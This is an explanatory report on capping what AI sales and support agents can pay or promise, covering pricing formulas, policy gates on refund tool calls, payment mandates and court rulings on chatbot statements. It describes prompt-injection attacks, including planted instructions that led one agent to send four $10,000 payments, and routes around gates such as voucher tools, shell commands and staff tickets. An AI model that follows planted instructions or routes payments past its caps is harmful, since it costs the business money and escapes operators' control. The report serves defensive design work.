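The pricing formula never processes the carrier's messages, so Nguyen and colleagues argue that their pricing code is safe from prompt injection. But something still has to turn each message into a number the formula can use. In their experiment, the carriers' prompts required a fixed format for rates and clear signals of acceptance or refusal, but real carriers have no such prompts.

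The broker can reduce the risk by never answering with a bare "yes". It could have its renderer write "We can agree at {price}, including fuel and all other charges" and treat the deal as open until the carrier confirms. The price and the main terms are then in the broker's own words, as in Fan and colleagues' rule that an acceptance must match a quote already held by the code. This requires an extra message, and a carrier in a hurry may take another load. The shop faces less risk, since its customers mostly accept offers that the ledger already includes. If it mistakes "yes, but what about the postage?" for an acceptance of the $150, it pays a refund it was already willing to pay.

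### What the shop and the broker give up

A formula can't detect when it is worth making an exception for a stubborn opponent. The freight simulation included "hardliner" carriers, which barely moved from their opening price, and "anchoring" carriers, which opened very high and then conceded slowly. The table compares the formula with the language model that set its own prices.

| Type of carrier | Deals closed by the formula | Deals closed by the language model |
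|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Anchoring | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| All five types | 64.4% | 69.6% |

The overall difference could be chance, because the formula handled only 225 negotiations in this comparison. In the deals it closed, the formula also saved more, 69% of the range between the maximum and minimum rates compared with 64%. The better choice depends on how much it costs when nobody hauls a load. The rule against lowering an offer also has a drawback. In the larger test, the broker reached a deal in 65.1% of negotiations overall, but in only 29.7% of those where a falling target forced it to keep repeating an old offer.

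TERMS-Bench shows that a crude formula can bargain much worse than a language model. Three rules that conceded a fixed share of the remaining distance each round captured 27–39% of the available gain. The language models captured 52–69%, except for GPT-4o-mini, which captured 19%. But some of the models bargained better when they saw only the opponent's prices and actions, not its messages. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the gain in the deals it closed rose from 67.8% to 71.8%, and Grok 4.20's from 59.6% to 63.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to friendly or threatening language.

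So the shop can have both a good bargainer and a hard limit. One model could take the typed history of requests and offers and propose an amount. Code would lower any amount above the cap, and a second model would write the message around the placeholder. The first model could still vary its offers freely up to the cap. Because its input leaves out the customer's pleas, they can't influence the amount, but the model also can't account for a particular customer who deserves more than usual.

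Terms without a price are harder to limit. The freight formula handles only the rate for the journey. Nguyen and colleagues leave pickup times, payment terms and waiting charges to later work, although a carrier might well accept $100 less for a convenient pickup time. Similarly, the shop's customer might prefer a quick repair to $150. If the shop's price table gives the repair a value, code can offer it through a placeholder, as it does a refund. Otherwise, the agent has to refuse the request or pass it to a person.

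How often that happens depends on the business. A shop that mostly refunds broken grinders could probably cover nearly every request with a short list of extras. A car dealer who trades off the price against the loan terms, the service plan and the trade-in value would need a much longer list and would have to keep revising its values.

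## Caps enforced on tool calls and payments

An agent can make a payment only through a tool call, even if it chooses its own refunds, so a gate can check the amount there without an extractor. The difficulty is making sure that every payment goes through the gate and that the gate compares the right numbers.

### A refund passes through the gate

In computer security, a check of this kind is called a reference monitor. Every request must pass through it before taking effect, the restricted party can't alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify. So only the shop's gate may hold the key to the payment service. If the agent's software also has a copy, the agent can refund money without going through the gate, however good the gate's rule is.

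Suppose a customer writes that part of order 48213 arrived damaged, and that customer has already had a $50 credit this month. The agent decides to refund $120 and calls `issue_refund` with the order number, the amount in cents and a reason from a fixed list. The gate rejects the call if an argument is missing or has the wrong type. If the call passes this check, the gate collects the other facts it needs from the shop's own systems.

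| Fact | Where the gate gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order | the model's tool call | 48213 |
| Amount | the model's tool call | 12,000 cents |
| Customer | the login session | customer 17 |
| Currency | the order database | US dollars |
| Paid for the order, and already refunded | the order database | 64,000 cents and 0 |
| Committed to this customer this month | the ledger | 5,000 cents |
| Cap | the gate's settings | 20,000 cents |

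The model can't raise the limit by misreporting the order total or the currency, because the call has no fields for them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate based on a similar principle, which takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't invent an approval. The shop has to be stricter about money, because a customer's message can show that she accepted a refund but not that she paid $640 or that a manager approved an exception.

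The rule itself is short. Here it is in Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  resource.customer == context.customer &&
  context.cents > 0 &&
  resource.refunded_cents + context.cents <= resource.paid_cents &&
  context.committed_cents + context.cents <= 20000
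};
```

In this rule, `resource` is the order and `context` holds the amount, the customer and the ledger total. The order must belong to the customer, the refunds for it can't exceed what she paid, and the month's commitments can't exceed $200. If the refund fulfills a promise already in the ledger, the gate leaves that promise out of `committed_cents` to avoid counting the same money twice.

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the gate blocks the refund if the ledger total is missing. A rule that instead forbids refunds that take the total above $200 could let the refund through. Yu and colleagues prefer rules that require a condition because a prohibition with a missing fact "passes silently".

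In the example, 5,000 + 12,000 is 17,000 cents, so the gate allows the refund. It reserves the amount in the ledger and calls the payment service. Once the agent receives the result, it can tell the customer that her $120 refund went through. If she asks for another $60, the total would be 23,000 cents, so the gate refuses.

A refusal should include a reason. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that either refused without explanation or named the broken rule and gave a hint. After an unexplained refusal, agents repeated the call and got the same answer 30% of the time, compared with 22% after an explained one. The shop may still want to leave out the remaining balance, because an agent that learns there is $30 left may offer it.

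### Turning a written policy into rules

A programmer can write the $200 rule by hand and test it with refunds of $200.00 and $200.01. But a full refund policy may have dozens of clauses about time limits, payment methods and damaged goods. Three systems published in 2026 use language models to draft the rules, and they differ in which mistakes they can catch afterwards.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the operator's policy documents. Cedar's own tools then check for syntax errors, nonexistent fields, conflicting rules and rules that can never have any effect, and Gemini gets up to three attempts to fix any problems. A smaller model also compares the rules with the original text. If Gemini writes 200000 instead of 20000, the rule is still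 valid Cedar, so only the smaller model can catch the mistake, and it has the same weaknesses as any language-model judge.

NOMOS prevents that mistake by not letting the model write numbers. People prepare a list of conditions, each with code that evaluates it, and the model chooses which condition applies to which tools. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the choices made in a majority of the runs. For the shop, a programmer would write the condition "this would take the month's total above $200", and the model would only have to attach it to the refund and voucher tools.

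The model can still choose the wrong tools for a rule to block. One retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. Yu and colleagues catch such deadlocks with ordinary code that compares lists of names. Their compiler repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. When they turned off all the checks on a separate set of drafts, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

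LEANGUARD verifies the gate itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote its policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They gave the policy language a separate mathematical definition and proved that the gate's code allows a call exactly when the call is permitted under that definition. A rule can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. If any fact is missing or malformed, the gate refuses the call.

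The proof assumes that the policy is right, the facts are accurate and no call bypasses the gate. A model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them. If someone had typed $2,000 instead of $200, the gate would provably enforce a cap of $2,000. The facts can also be wrong. In the tests, another language model recorded what the customer had agreed to, and it sometimes made mistakes, such as leaving out a limit the customer had put on a payment.

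### What the gates stopped, and what they stopped by mistake

NOMOS and LEANGUARD both ran on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact a company and the agent must follow the company's written policy. In the table, a "write" is a tool call that changes something, such as a booking or an order. The LEANGUARD row gives task success with explained refusals.

| Test | Violations without the gate | With the gate | Tasks solved without the gate | With the gate |
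|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% of writes | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% of writes | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| LEANGUARD, airline, retail and telecoms | at least 33 calls | 0 | 72.7% | 70.9% |

LEANGUARD let through zero forbidden calls by design, because the same rules define a forbidden call and block it. The 33 calls come from 1,390 conversations with five Qwen models of different sizes. That count is a minimum because the researchers can't check from a recording whether the customer had consented.

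Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is a harder test, and they did count missing consent. Missing consent was the most common reason for a refusal in both of their tests, which probably explains much of the gap between 33 calls and the 422 violations they found without a gate. Their result also depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the airline figure without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

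Of the 40 retail violations that got past NOMOS, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where a refund may go. A shop that compiles its policy automatically should therefore check that each clause about money has a rule.

The effect on task success varied. NOMOS's airline gain could be chance for single attempts, but it was clearer when the agent had to solve the same task two, three or four times without a failure. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 writes in 250 conversations, compared with 413 without the gate. This suggests that an agent can pass many of the airline tasks by doing nothing. The retail results are more relevant to a shop, and LEANGUARD's success rate on those tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explained refusals.

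NOMOS mistakenly refused at least four cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows, because its rule blocked every change to a basic-economy booking. The hand-written rules contained the same error and matched all 228 refusals that NOMOS's airline rules produced on recorded conversations. The researchers found the error only by checking another model's objections to the refusals against the transcripts.

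Rules about who may receive money can also block legitimate tasks. In a banking test, NOMOS refused a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In a workplace messaging test, where agents often have to act on names and links they find in messages, task success without any attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A cap on the amount avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the agent found the recipient. Its false refusals are mostly large refunds that a supervisor would have approved.

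The evidence for automatically generated Cedar rules is weaker. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of an agent that works with medical records, using a policy of 88 rules, 23 of which other researchers had already coded by hand. With those 23 in force, the Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to the Cedar rules' wider coverage. But the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, and nobody measured how much useful work would have remained.

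This looks worse in a replay than it would in live use, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate who the patient was and to get confirmation, which a live agent could have done. Some of the other rules came from an existing system's code rather than the written policy.

### Limits held by the payment system

A limit enforced by a bank or card company would still apply if the shop's gate had a bug or the shop overlooked a route around it, because the limit is outside the shop's software. The simplest version is a card number that works only once or only up to a fixed amount. The card issuer declines any larger charge, whatever the agent has written. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that Visa is building payment systems for AI agents with spending limits and approval controls.

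These limits apply to purchases, while the shop's agent mostly gives refunds. The agent might use such a card to order a replacement part from another supplier. For refunds, the shop could give the gate a separate account holding only $2,000. That limits the total loss across all customers but doesn't enforce the $200 limit for each customer.

Google announced a more detailed system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of signed authorisation, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online orders, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the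 funds.

If the user is present, she approves the exact purchase. If she isn't, she signs in advance "open" mandates that contain her limits. The agent later fills in and signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase, and the other companies compare them with the open ones. The table follows version 0.2 of the specification. The credential provider is the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet.

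| Limit | Where it is written | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | `max`, `min` and `currency` in `payment.amount_range` | credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Total of several payments | `payment.budget`, used with `payment.agent_recurrence` | credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Permitted recipients of the money | the allowed-payee constraint in the payment mandate | credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
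| Products and quantities | `checkout.line_items` | the merchant |
| Permitted merchants | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | the merchant |

The merchant's payment processor must also check that the payment credential belongs to this purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate with the agent. The screen where the user approves the mandate can't rely on a language model either. So the credential provider receives the limit in a field that the user has signed and the agent can't change.

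Reuse is harder to control because the specification relies on the shopping agent to prevent it, even though it also treats an agent as a potential attacker. Once the agent has presented an open mandate, it may not present another until it receives a rejection. A credential provider that wants a firm limit should keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

A total budget needs such a record in any case. FARIGATE, a gate that accepts AP2 mandates, records the budget and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. An operator can therefore have a signed $200 budget and a system that doesn't total payments against it.

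The spending record must also carry over when the mandate changes. Dakota, a payment provider with its own system of mandates, used to count spending separately for each mandate. To change a limit, the customer had to cancel the mandate and create another, which gave the agent a full new budget. Now, if an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left instead of the 20,000 it would have had before.

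Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes separate limits for each recipient and for all recipients together, and both count scheduled payments that haven't gone out yet. This is close to what the shop needs, a $200 limit for each customer and a larger limit for all customers together.

### How money still gets past the check

A gate can enforce the wrong rule. In one of NOMOS's development tests, a phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The compiler instead produced a rule against asking for payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed all the structural checks, but Yu and colleagues found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in recorded conversations that the agent had completed successfully.

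The shop could replay last month's refunds in the same way, but this test finds only rules that refuse too much. A cap mistakenly set at $2,000 would refuse almost nothing and pass the test. The test also needs recorded examples. In the airline recordings, no successful conversation included a call to `send_certificate`, the tool for giving customers compensation, so the replay couldn't test the rule on it. The shop should also make up calls just above the cap for every tool that gives something away, and confirm that the gate refuses them.

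A shop can usually return value through several tools, such as refunds, vouchers, credit notes, free replacements or a lower price on an order that hasn't shipped. If the $200 rule covers only `issue_refund`, the agent can refund $200 and add a $500 voucher. Separate $200 limits on refunds and vouchers would still allow $400 in total. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a related problem, in which calls that are harmless alone become unsafe together. Their rules gave the correct result in all 20 test scenarios, but performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether tools behave as described.

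A tool can also have a rule that never takes effect. In an early version of NOMOS's rules, one prohibition checked a field called `recipient`, but the email tool's field was named `recipients`, so the rule found no recipient and let every email through. In the messaging test, all 15 successful attacks used a tool whose rule was inactive for this reason. The shop would have the same problem if a rule checked `amount` but the voucher tool's field was named `value`.

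Sankar and colleagues avoid this by refusing any call whose effect the gate can't determine. In their security tests, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 such calls, almost half of them general commands to the operating system. An agent that can run such commands, or use a browser logged in to the shop's staff website, can issue a refund in many ways, and a rule on one refund tool covers only one of them.

A payment over the cap can also go out through an employee. If the agent writes "Refund of $260 approved, please process" in a support ticket, somebody may pay it through the shop's ordinary software. The staff software should check the same ledger and show what the gate approved, not just the agent's summary. Staff can still make exceptions, but they should know when they are making one.

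The gate and the payment service may read the same number in different units. For example, the gate may read 15,000 as cents and approve a $150 refund, while the payment service reads it as dollars and pays $15,000. The safest arrangement is to convert the amount once, before comparing it with the cap, and pass the converted value and its currency to the payment service. Published specifications can be unclear about units too. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines `max` as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. A company that follows the definition would write $200 as 20000, which a company that follows the example may read as $20,000.

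Mistakes with units can also stop harmless payments. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench, 72 failed because of a technical fault in handling price precision rather than a policy violation.

Finally, the rule may limit each call when the operator meant to limit the total. The simulated $500 gate described earlier compared each refund with its limit, so a version without a ledger would allow ten refunds of $400. In NOMOS's banking tests, the rules restricted who could receive money but not how much. Planted instructions led the Llama-3.3-70B agent to send four payments of $10,000 to a known recipient, although the user had only asked a question. A limit of $10,000 per payment would have allowed all four.

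LEANGUARD's telecoms rules likewise left out the policy's limit on the total extra data a customer could receive. AP2 has separate fields for per-payment and total limits, but an operator can fill in the wrong one. A maximum of $200 in `payment.amount_range` applies to each payment. If the mandate allows repeated use and has no `payment.budget`, the total depends on how many times the agent may use the mandate.

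### What a complete gate guarantees

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the amounts that the shop gives one customer in a month, including vouchers and other credits at the values the shop has set for them. Suppose each of them passes the gate, the gate has the correct amounts, and the ledger adds each amount before the payment goes out. Then

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 200,

whatever the customer writes and whatever the agent decides. A complete gate makes the cap binding on the money that moves. It puts no limit on what the agent says.

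Sankar and colleagues' security tests included attacks that succeed if the agent merely writes something harmful, such as a false statement of company policy. These attacks worked in 41.0% of cases without LEANGUARD and 30.2% with it. Across all the security tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate, and the gate had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harms included telling a customer the wrong amount for a bill.

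The shop can reduce the risk by having the agent call the refund tool and see the result before it mentions an amount. This seems to have worked in one of NOMOS's airline conversations, where the gate refused a second attempt at a booking and the agent told the customer that it couldn't complete it. But a gate on tool calls can't make the agent wait for the result or report it correctly.

Automatically correcting a refused call could bring an over-limit refund within the cap, but it wouldn't change what the agent had already promised the customer. LEANGUARD includes a tool that searches for a permitted version of a refused call, for example by reducing a payment of 70 to 40 when only 40 remains in the budget. So far the researchers have run it only on recorded refusals.

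## When an over-limit promise binds the business anyway

Suppose the shop's agent writes, "You'll get the full $260 back for the grinder," and then calls the refund tool. The gate blocks the payment because it would exceed the $200 cap. The customer still has the message and can take it to court. Whether the shop owes her $260 depends on contract law, the law on careless statements and consumer law. These laws differ between countries, and courts have so far reached different conclusions in chatbot cases.

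### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused.

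Moffatt won because the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not because the chatbot had made a contract. Such a claim has five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The correct page didn't help Air Canada either, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

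The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost of two bereavement fares, but the itemised fares and taxes in the decision give C$670.88. The award is C$20 too low because two of the decision's totals are each wrong by C$10.

The shop's liability can depend on whether a customer sues for negligence or breach of contract. A negligence claim compensates her for what she lost by relying on a statement, while a contract claim can give her what the shop promised. If the agent promises $260 for a grinder she already owns, and she does nothing before the shop corrects the mistake, a negligence claim like Moffatt's would get her little. If she has already bought a replacement she couldn't otherwise afford, she may have a real loss. The shop could also defend a negligence claim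 by showing that it took reasonable care, for example by checking its agent's messages, but that care wouldn't excuse a breach of contract.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the decision deserves. In a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Kelvin Low asked on the same list whether Air Canada's conditions would have held up against a consumer. The tribunal didn't have to decide that, because Air Canada never submitted the relevant ones. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported South African case on a chatbot's statements but think courts there may well adopt similar reasoning.

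### Later rulings

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and called the summaries Google's own statements. Although the case concerned accusations rather than promises, the court, like the Canadian tribunal, held that a company is responsible for what its AI says, even if a careful reader could have found the error.

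A Chinese case did involve a promise, and the user lost. In June 2025 a chatbot app invented a university campus, told the user it would pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that the user sued there for ¥9,999. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

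The news site Sixth Tone reports two of the court's reasons: an AI has no civil status and so cannot itself make a legally binding expression of intent, and the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The first reason would help any operator in China. The second would help the shop much less, because the shop uses its agent to settle refunds and gives it a tool for paying them, whereas the developer of a general chatbot never asked it to offer compensation for its wrong answers.

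None of these three rulings enforced a chatbot's promise as a contract, so the shop has to start from the general rules to judge whether the $260 promise is a contract.

### Offer, acceptance and authority

A contract normally requires one side to make an offer and the other to accept it. Which side made the offer affects how long the shop has to correct a mistake. If the agent writes, "We can offer you $260 to settle this," the shop can usually withdraw the offer until the customer accepts. But if she writes, "Pay me $260 and I'll drop my complaint," and the agent answers, "That's fair, I'll sort it out," the agent has accepted her offer, and there may be a contract as soon as its reply arrives. The shop should therefore have its agent answer demands with an offer of its own, even when it intends to pay the full amount.

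In common-law countries such as Canada, the customer generally has to give something in return for a promise to bind the business. Dropping a disputed claim or sending back the grinder can be enough, but an unprompted $50 credit may be only a promised gift. In many countries, consumer law also gives buyers of faulty goods a right to a refund. If the customer has that right, the cap doesn't reduce what the shop owes her, whatever the agent wrote.

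Even if no employee saw the message, that alone doesn't make the contract invalid under Article 5 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text from the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL (2025) that countries can copy into their own law. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

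UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own, and treats their lack of legal personality as a reason to attribute their output to the person behind them. The Hangzhou court started from nearly the same idea but took it as a reason to find no binding promise. The guide adds that attribution doesn't settle liability, which depends on other law.

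The remaining question is whether the agent had authority to promise $260. A business can be bound by an employee who exceeds private instructions if the business made the employee appear to have that authority. If courts treat an AI agent similarly, the shop can't rely on a cap in the system prompt or the gate against a customer who couldn't see it. She sees a support chat under the shop's name, perhaps one that has paid her a refund before. Announcing that the agent can approve at most $200 would make a larger promise less believable, but it would also let every customer know to ask for $200.

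### When a mistake releases the business

The shop could argue that the $260 was a mistake. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision, sets out when this argument works in Singapore, whose contract law comes from English common law. The mistake must normally concern a fundamental term, such as the price. If the other party knew of the mistake or deliberately ignored the obvious, there is no contract. If the other party didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

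Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on the exchange, so few orders were left. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, when it found too few orders. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether at around that price for two customers who had traded with borrowed funds. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

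The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Because both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, not to exploit other traders' errors. The judges also found that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

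Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The shop's case is simpler if the customer reads the message herself, because a court can ask what she knew when she accepted. A $260 refund for a $260 grinder would look normal to her, but if the agent confused cents with dollars and offered $26,000, she would surely know something was wrong. So the law on mistake can protect the shop from absurd promises, but not from plausible ones just above the cap.

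If the customer's own AI agent accepts the offer, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. The majority's test was for deterministic programs, and nobody programs a language model's individual replies. UNCITRAL considered a rule about the state of mind behind automated actions but left the question to judges.

The Model Law also has an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business didn't expect it. The shop would probably fail both conditions. Its agent writes 500 over-limit messages a month, so the shop should expect more of them, and a customer has no reason to find $260 surprising.

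### The dispute over BMW Toronto

Opinions differ on whether BMW Toronto's chatbot made a binding deal for Zack Giacomelli's car. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from the car dealers' association UCDA, argues that there was no enforceable contract. It says Giacomelli legally rejected the C$27,162.79 offer by countering with a higher figure, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer at once. UCDA adds that Ontario law requires a signed written contract, which didn't exist, and that the chatbot wasn't registered with OMVIC, the province's regulator for car sales, as a human salesperson must be.

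The lawyer CBC consulted agreed that Giacomelli hadn't accepted the first offer, Edelstein reports, but thought it was reasonable to believe there was a deal. UCDA's account omits the chatbot's "sounds reasonable" and its appointment to "lock in" the deal. Both matter because a counteroffer is itself an offer, which the chatbot could have accepted.

As the first section noted, the chatbot's wording leaves it unclear whether it accepted the higher price, and a price that someone still has to lock in isn't final. If the chatbot did accept, the two sides agreed on the higher price, not the C$27,162.79 the dealership eventually paid. If it didn't, they hadn't agreed on either price. Giacomelli could argue that he was only asking whether the dealership would go higher, which wouldn't have ended the first offer, but he would still have had to accept that offer before the phone call. UCDA is therefore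 probably right that there was no contract at C$27,162.79, though its argument about the counteroffer doesn't rule out a contract at the higher price.

The dealership would have had trouble proving an obvious mistake. Its offer was about 36% above its own valuation, compared with 250 times the market price in the Singapore case, and Jalopnik called the offer reasonable. According to The Autopian, the chatbot also explained that the deal would leave "no money owing, and no cash back". That made an offer matching the loan balance to the cent look deliberate, when it might otherwise have seemed suspicious.

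A claim like Moffatt's would also have been weak, because the salesperson called moments later and Giacomelli had little time to lose anything by relying on the messages.

### Notices that only issued quotes count

The shop could tell customers that the agent can discuss refunds but cannot grant them. A notice in the chat might read, "Only an offer with a reference number commits us. Nothing else our assistant writes is an offer." Code would then check each offer against the cap before issuing it with a number. In the notation of the first section, the notice lowers v, the amount a message commits the shop to. This leaves fewer binding promises for the extractor to find, though it doesn't make the extractor better at finding them.

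This should work best between businesses, which can agree on the rule in advance. The Model Law lets parties decide for themselves how to attribute automated actions and how to treat unexpected ones. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting contract terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved. Their draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome:

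- an action outside the limits stated in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected
- an action that departs from the settings the user chose for its own system in accordance with the contract

A company whose agent buys from suppliers could use the first definition and put its limit in the contract, so that both sides know it. A supplier should be wary of the third definition, because it may not be able to see the buyer's settings. The draft is for dealings between businesses and warns that the terms would need changes for consumers, whom the law protects against unfair terms.

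The other side also has to know about the notice. Quoine had posted a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The Singapore judges held that this statement never became part of Quoine's agreement with users, because posting it didn't alert users to a new term. It looked like a summary of risks, and the agreement called completed orders "irreversible". So the shop should show its notice in the chat before the customer asks for money, not on a separate page of conditions.

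The agent can still undermine the notice by contradicting it. If it writes, "No need to wait for a reference number, your $260 is approved," a reasonable customer may believe that message over the notice because it is newer and more specific. Even if the notice prevents a contract, she may have a claim for a careless statement if she relies on the message and loses money. The shop could argue that her reliance was unreasonable because the notice was in the same chat. This is a better argument than Air Canada's, which depended on a linked page, but it weakens each time the agent contradicts the notice.

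The notice and the extractor can each partly make up for the other's gaps. An extractor easily finds "$260 is approved" but misses "sounds reasonable", which is much less likely to bind the shop when the notice is on the screen. The shop also has to follow its own rule. If it regularly pays refunds without a reference number, customers can argue that the number doesn't matter, much as earlier text-message deals counted against the flax farmer who sent a thumbs-up.

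A notice doesn't exempt the shop from consumer law. In Britain, the consumer and competition regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026), makes a business responsible if its agent breaks the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this applies even if another company supplied the agent. The regulator compares this to a business's responsibility for an employee, and fines can reach 10% of global turnover, according to Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*. If the shop's agent keeps promising refunds that never arrive, the regulator could find this misleading to customers, even if none of the promises is a contract.

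### What a prompt correction changes

Suppose the agent offers a customer $260 to settle her complaint about the grinder. She has had no notice of the agent's limit and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The effect of a correction depends on when it reaches her.

| When the correction arrives | Contract claim | Claim for a careless statement |
|---|---|---|
| Before she accepts or acts on the offer | None, because the offer has ended | None, because she has lost nothing |
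| After she accepts, but before she spends anything | The shop probably owes $260 | Little or nothing |
| After she accepts and buys a replacement | The shop probably owes $260 | Any loss from the purchase, if she reasonably relied on the offer |

Acting quickly doesn't entitle the shop to cancel on its own after the customer has accepted. Quoine reversed its trades within a day and still broke its contract. But a fast correction can prevent further losses. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask about the fare, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying after the trip. A correction during that call could at least have prevented the second booking, five days later. Air Canada didn't admit that the chatbot had used "misleading words" until February 2023.

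When the gate blocks a refund, software can check whether the agent has already promised it and, if so, immediately send a prepared correction with the right amount. This misses refunds that the agent promises but never tries to issue, so the shop still needs to check the agent's messages. The British regulator also expects businesses to fix the cause quickly, for example by changing the agent's prompt, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

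A smaller payment doesn't settle the matter unless the customer agrees. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon and wanted to deduct it from the damages, but the tribunal refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it. If the shop wants to send $200 instead of the promised $260, it should first get the customer to agree that this settles the complaint. Otherwise it may still owe her the other $60, and disputing that could easily cost more than paying it.
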